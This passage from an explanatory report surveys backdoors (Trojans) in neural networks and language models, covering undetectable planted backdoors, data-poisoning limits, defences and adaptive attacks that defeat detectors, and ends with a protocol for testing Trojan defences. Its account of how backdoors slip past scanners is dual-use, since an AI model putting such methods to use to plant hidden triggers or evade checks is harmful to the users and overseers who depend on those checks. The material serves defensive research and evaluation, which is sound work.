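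In the lattice-based version of the white-box result, somebody without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They built a different Trojan for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. It lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which others cannot do efficiently. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. The tampered and honest networks are so alike statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which.

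None of these results covers the large language models that companies download, whose training adjusts all the layers. Detectors can still catch attackers who use ordinary methods. A customer who pays for training can demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, and should also supply the random numbers. Such proofs add a lot of computation, and they don't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

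An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers Trojans in which a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the rule enters training only through the labels. If the attacker's training can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can use the same training to learn it, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

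Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models learned it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on all 16 numbers and secret weights, both did no better than guessing. These results are only partly reassuring, because a defender rarely has thousands of labelled triggers. In another test, the defender had to find the triggers by trigger inversion, which worked when a trigger consisted of up to eight separate strings but failed in most runs with ten. The proof also does not cover Trojans planted by editing weights, or training inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule.

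### Removing a Trojan without finding it

A defender may still avoid a Trojan's effects even if nobody can detect it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, and accuracy suffers little if the correct answers change smoothly from one input to the next. But an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

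Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another weakness. An attacker who controls the model can make it wrong everywhere near a chosen input, so nearly all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. They instead query the model at random points that may be far from the input, and work out the answer from its outputs there.

Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, but the model has a Trojan that makes it answer 100 for an input of 3. The defender queries the model at 5 and 8, gets 10 and 16, and extends the line through those two points back to 3, which gives 6. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against an occasional bad answer. The attacker can't corrupt most of the points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

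With many inputs, the method picks random points on a line through the case in question. Errors grow with the number of inputs $n$, though the number of queries does not. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, the basic version requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all cases. With 1,000 inputs and an allowed error of 1, that is 0.00005. The proof also assumes that the correct answers are close to a linear function and that cases are spread evenly over a known region.

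Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar method for polynomials, and another that builds a complete clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All these methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the model that the defender can't check by measuring its accuracy. They could suit a model that predicts a quantity with a simple, known form. Recognising a stop sign or writing code has no such form, so these methods do not yet help the software company.

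### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender who sees an input has an advantage over one who inspects a model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study when this advantage makes defence possible.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model from a known class of models.
2. Chance picks the trigger, an input drawn from that distribution.
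3. The attacker replaces the model with another from the same class. The new model must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ on at most a share $q$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could give the original and altered models symmetrical roles, and the defender could do no better than guess.

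With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $q$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. It measures a class's flexibility, much as Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity measures its room for triggers. The defender's strategy, like Levine and Feizi's, relies on voting. The defender takes many small random samples of inputs labelled by the suspect model, uses each one to predict the label of the input being checked, and rejects that input if most predictions disagree with the model's answer. The samples must be small enough that most contain no altered inputs.

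For example, suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the Trojan affects one input in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs and, with enough votes, will win at least 98.5% of the time. If the Trojan affects one input in 10,000, the samples can contain only about 2,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees nothing. A neural network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights, so for a network with 11 million weights, the Trojan might have to affect far fewer than one input in 11 million for the proof to guarantee anything.

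Guarantees also depend on the defender's computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn every model in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. But if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits. This obfuscation rewrites programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. An attacker could use it to hide the special treatment of the trigger inside the circuit, and even a defender with both the circuit and the trigger could not recognise that treatment.

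Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are evenly distributed, an answer that takes 20 questions to reach applies to only one input in $2^{20}$ (about a million). A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a long series of questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, less than 0.1% of ordinary inputs need more than 20 questions, so the defender can flag those that do. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

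A developer could imitate the voting strategy by training several new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then flagging any new input on which their answers differ from the suspect model's. However, the proof would not cover the software company's agent. If the trigger is a file path containing the company's name, the attacker has chosen it deliberately, and it may appear in many of the company's ordinary requests. The new models could then learn the Trojan too, and give the same answers as the agent when the trigger appears.

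## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most defences come without a proof, so a defender has to judge them by tests. Tests with old attacks can mislead, since those attacks may fail only because they were designed without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge. Researchers studying adversarial examples came to expect adaptive attacks in every evaluation after most published defences failed a series of re-tests.

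### How adaptive attacks became the standard

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from one leading conference whose developers had argued, but not proved, that they would withstand white-box attackers. Seven only hid their weaknesses by obfuscating the gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits the developers had set for attackers.

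One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Under the strongest attack its developers tested, its accuracy was 32.8%. They considered an attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack over the whole range of random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

Another defence combined a new way of encoding pixel values with adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack fell from the reported 80% to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The combination was less robust because the developers had trained the model against a weak attack. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector that Jin and colleagues later tried on Trojans, missed adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about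 the detector.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, it has to be tested against a new adaptive attack. The developers have the harder task, because they have to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

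*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 newer defences. The developers of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own, and most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss.

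*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts an even earlier re-test, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tried. The table compares the three re-tests.

| Year of re-test | Defences | Defeated, at least partly | Share that the developers had tested adaptively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | Close to zero |
| 2018 | 9 | 7 | One third |
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all |

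Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so we cannot infer from the result what share of all defences would fail. They accept that some of the techniques may improve robustness. But their result shows that a developer's own adaptive test can be far too weak.

They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies this with a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier ones. The researchers compared it with the best standard testing tool on 24 defences. For ten of them it found 3.0–50.8% more adversarial examples, and for the rest its attacks were about as strong or stronger. A defence might still pass such a test if beating it requires a new idea.

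Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Some defences against adversarial examples, such as adversarial training and randomised smoothing, have held up. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, proof and practical robustness.

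### When the attacker moves first

An attacker has to plant a Trojan before the defender acts, so an adaptive Trojan attack is one whose designer knows, or correctly guesses, which defence will follow. Against a screening system, the attacker acts twice, first when planting the Trojan and again when choosing the input that carries the trigger.

Committing first is a disadvantage if the defender makes random choices afterwards. Let $S(a,D_r)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$ when the defender's random choices are $r$. An adaptive test tries to estimate

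$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_r\big[S(a,D_r)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that the threat model allows. The average over $r$ is inside the maximum because the attacker has to choose $a$ without knowing $r$. Suppose a defender picks one of ten checks at random, and any given Trojan can get past only three of them. An attacker who commits first succeeds 30% of the time. If the attacker could see the choice before planting the Trojan, and each check had some Trojan that it missed, the attacker would always succeed.

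If a published scanner makes no random choices, an attacker can run it too and keep making Trojaned models until one passes. If the scanner misses 5% of Trojaned models and the misses are independent, this would take about 20 models on average. The scanner's detection rate on a fixed collection of models would then be a poor measure of how well it works against this attacker.

Adaptive tests also take more computing for Trojans than for adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues needed between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent for an attack, but they did not have to retrain the model. A Trojan attack may require a newly trained model for every attempt, and several models per attempt to average out random variation. In a large comparison of Trojan defences by Abad and colleagues, 2,798 runs with fixed attacks took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each.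 If adapting the attacks had taken 20 attempts per run, the comparison would have taken more than nine years on the same hardware.

### How often researchers test Trojan defences this way

Before running their comparison, Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on Trojan defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the defences had been evaluated with an adaptive attacker in mind. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. (The paper's introduction describes such tests as almost never done, but its own count contradicts this.)

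Trojan research therefore adopted adaptive evaluation, but less fully than research on adversarial examples, where nearly all the defences in the 2020 re-test had some. At most 58% of the Trojan defences had a good adaptive evaluation, because a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without testing against a strong one, as the 13 defeated defences show.

Other parts of the tests were often easy too. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have tiny images in ten classes, while about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were BadNets and one that blends a picture into the image, both from 2017. None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Most tests used visible triggers and wrong labels, and only nine papers reported measuring the attack's stealth. A defence could do well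 in such tests by detecting features of old attacks that a new attacker would have no reason to copy.

### What happened when others ran the tests

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common platform for testing eight attacks and 14 defences on image classifiers. Even without adaptive attacks, some of its results differed sharply from those reported by the defences' developers. STRIP, which blends each input with clean images, detected only 7% of the triggered images from a BadNets attack, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its developers had reported detecting more than 98% in their main tests, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Differences in the triggers and networks may explain some of this gap.

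STRIP did much better against the joint attack from *A Tale of Evil Twins*, which optimises the trigger and the model together. It detected 99% of the triggered images because the triggers were strong enough to still dominate the blended images, so a more powerful attack is not necessarily harder to detect.

Pang and colleagues then adapted the joint attack to four defences: STRIP, adversarial retraining, a scanner that looks for abnormal neurons, and a method that reconstructs each image before classifying it. Adaptation made the attack more effective against all four. With a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, it lowered STRIP's detection rate for triggered images by more than 85 percentage points. It also raised the attack's success rate against image reconstruction by 80 points.

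Adversarial retraining had looked like the most dependable of the four. It had lowered the success rate of each of the eight original attacks by at least 83 points, while reducing clean accuracy by about 11 points. From those results alone, a developer would have had little reason to expect the adapted attack to do better.

An attack adapted to one defence may still be easy to detect with another. Tan and Shokri's 2019 attack trains a model to represent clean and triggered inputs alike, which makes them harder to separate by their internal activations. But in tests by Pang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse gave these models an average anomaly index of 2.67, above its usual threshold of 2. The joint attack scored only 1.66, although it had not been adapted to Neural Cleanse.

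Abad and colleagues ran a larger comparison with about 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data in most tests, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and preserved the model's accuracy. The others left the Trojan working, ruined the model or failed to produce a result. The table shows averages for Metasift and three defences that had looked promising on smaller images. The ranges for CIFAR-100 cover the different poisoning rates.

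| Defence | When it acts | Attack success on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Result on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 8–68% | 9–13% | Attack success at most 1%, clean accuracy 66–80% |
| PDB | During training | 21–37% | 61–65% | Failed to run successfully |
| NAD | After training | 21–33% | 62–65% | Clean accuracy severely reduced |
| I-BAU | After training | 25–26% | 38–40% | Clean accuracy near zero |

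Metasift did well on the hardest dataset but made the models almost useless on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. So none of the four was a safe choice for an unfamiliar dataset.

These results may be too pessimistic, because Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings. They considered this the fairest method, since a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot tune a defence to it, but they accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. But the five attacks were fixed, so the comparison does not show how the defences would do against attackers who had prepared for them. Metasift's success on ImageNet-1K was likewise measured with three visible or distorting triggers and no attack aimed at Metasift.

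### Hidden tests in TrojAI

A developer can also overestimate a defence by adjusting it, perhaps unintentionally, to the models in the test. To guard against this, TrojAI's evaluators divided the models for most rounds into three sets. They published the training set, but kept the test set on their own servers and ran the teams' detectors there without internet access. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might still learn about the test set from their scores. The evaluators used the third set, the holdout set, to check for this.

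Reese and colleagues describe how this worked in an image-classification round from February 2021. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden sets, and passed the round's target. Across the teams examined, test results were not much better than holdout results, so there was no sign that teams had learned the answers from repeated submissions.

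The evaluators also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Several that did well on models from their own round did poorly on the others. One team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models than its earlier ones, which suggests that experience with varied Trojans helped. But many detectors remained sensitive to training details unrelated to whether a model contains a Trojan, such as the learning rate.

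Although hidden sets stop the defender from adapting to the test, the attacks in them don't adapt to the defence. Pang and colleagues point out that TrojAI's attacks were fixed, so teams could not measure how their detectors would do against an attacker who knew how the detectors worked. The evaluators sometimes considered existing detectors when designing a round. For a set of models that recognise malicious Android apps, the best detector they tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one kind of attack. Considering existing detectors made the round harder, but nobody designed new attacks in response to each team's submission.

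The rules for choosing test models can also hide a detector's weakness. Four language-model detectors got their perfect scores in a round where every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. One of them did no better than about chance on weaker Trojans, which came from models that had failed this requirement.

In the question-answering round, detectors performed well on the rejected models, even though most of the triggers had success scores of only 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Defenders still need to test weak Trojans, because an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

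Good tests become harder to run as models grow. TrojAI's image-classification rounds each had 100 to 288 hidden test models, plus a holdout set of the same size. The round with the four perfect scores had 12 test models and no holdout set. If half of the 12 contained Trojans, a detector that caught all six could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level.

TrojAI also used fixed Trojans in the tests that showed a benefit from combining several teams' detectors. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences against adversarial examples is usually not much stronger than its strongest part, because an attacker can adapt to all of them together. A defender who relies on several Trojan detectors should therefore test the whole combination against an attacker who adapts to it, rather than multiply the error rates of its parts.

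### A protocol for testing a Trojan defence

The failures in these re-tests suggest that researchers should check early whether the attacks work. This saves effort, because a defence cannot be credited with stopping an attack that never worked.

1. Write down the threat model, finish the defence and decide what result would count as failure. Any later change to the defence means repeating the tests.
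2. Run each attack without the defence and report its success rate. Two of the five attacks in the comparison by Abad and colleagues worked poorly on handwritten digits, so a low detection rate there was no evidence of a bad detector. The attack that Gao and colleagues designed against adversarial training had a similar problem, since it was weak even against ordinary training.
3. Apply the defence to clean models. This measures false alarms and the harm done by unnecessary repairs. With no poison in the data, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the same comparison ranged from 4% to 82%, depending on the defence.
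4. Vary the triggers, poisoning rates, datasets and network designs, and keep some test models hidden from the developers. Include weak Trojans and simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones. One defence based on clustering left a BadNets trigger working 93.8% of the time.
5. Adapt the attack to the defence. Pang and colleagues recommend starting with attacks that change only the model, then trying those that partly optimise the trigger, those that optimise both together and finally those designed for the particular defence. People who did not develop the defence should carry out this step if possible, because they have more reason to look for its weaknesses.
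6. Repeat the tests and report the variation. In ten runs of the same BadNets attack, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences that Abad and colleagues examined.
7. Report clean accuracy, running time and memory use next to the attack success rate. Only about 5% of the surveyed papers reported running time, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy.

In the fifth step, a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of this for adversarial examples, such as an attack that does not improve when allowed larger changes, or random search that succeeds where gradient search fails. Trojan tests can use similar checks. If the adapted attack does worse than the original, or stops working when the attacker can poison more data, the attack probably needs more work before anyone concludes that the defence is effective.

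The results should include the most successful attack as well as the average. Suppose a repair reduces the success rates of four attacks to zero but leaves a fifth at 100%. The average is only 20%, but an attacker who knew about the repair would choose the fifth attack. The results should also include clean accuracy, because attack success rates don't show whether the repaired model still works. I-BAU's attack success rates were among the most consistent across datasets in the comparison by Abad and colleagues, but on ImageNet-1K the repaired models could hardly classify anything.

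The number of test models matters too. The software company's threat model requires its checks to reject at least 95% of models with Trojans from each of three routes: poisoned web text, fine-tuning and edited weights. If the checks catch all ten test models from one route, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. To support a claim of 95% with 95% confidence, they would have to catch 59 out of 59, because a check with a 95% detection rate has just under a 5% chance of catching them all. The company would therefore need 177 Trojaned models for the three routes, plus 59 clean models with no false alarms to support its 5% limit on false alarms.

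Even these numbers apply only to the kinds of Trojan that the testers planted. The company could reduce the cost by using small edits and short fine-tuning runs where the threat model allows, but Trojans from poisoned pretraining text would remain expensive to reproduce. Abad and colleagues propose a public collection of baseline results, so that each developer doesn't have to repeat the standard attacks. The company could then spend more of its budget on attacks designed to evade its own checks.
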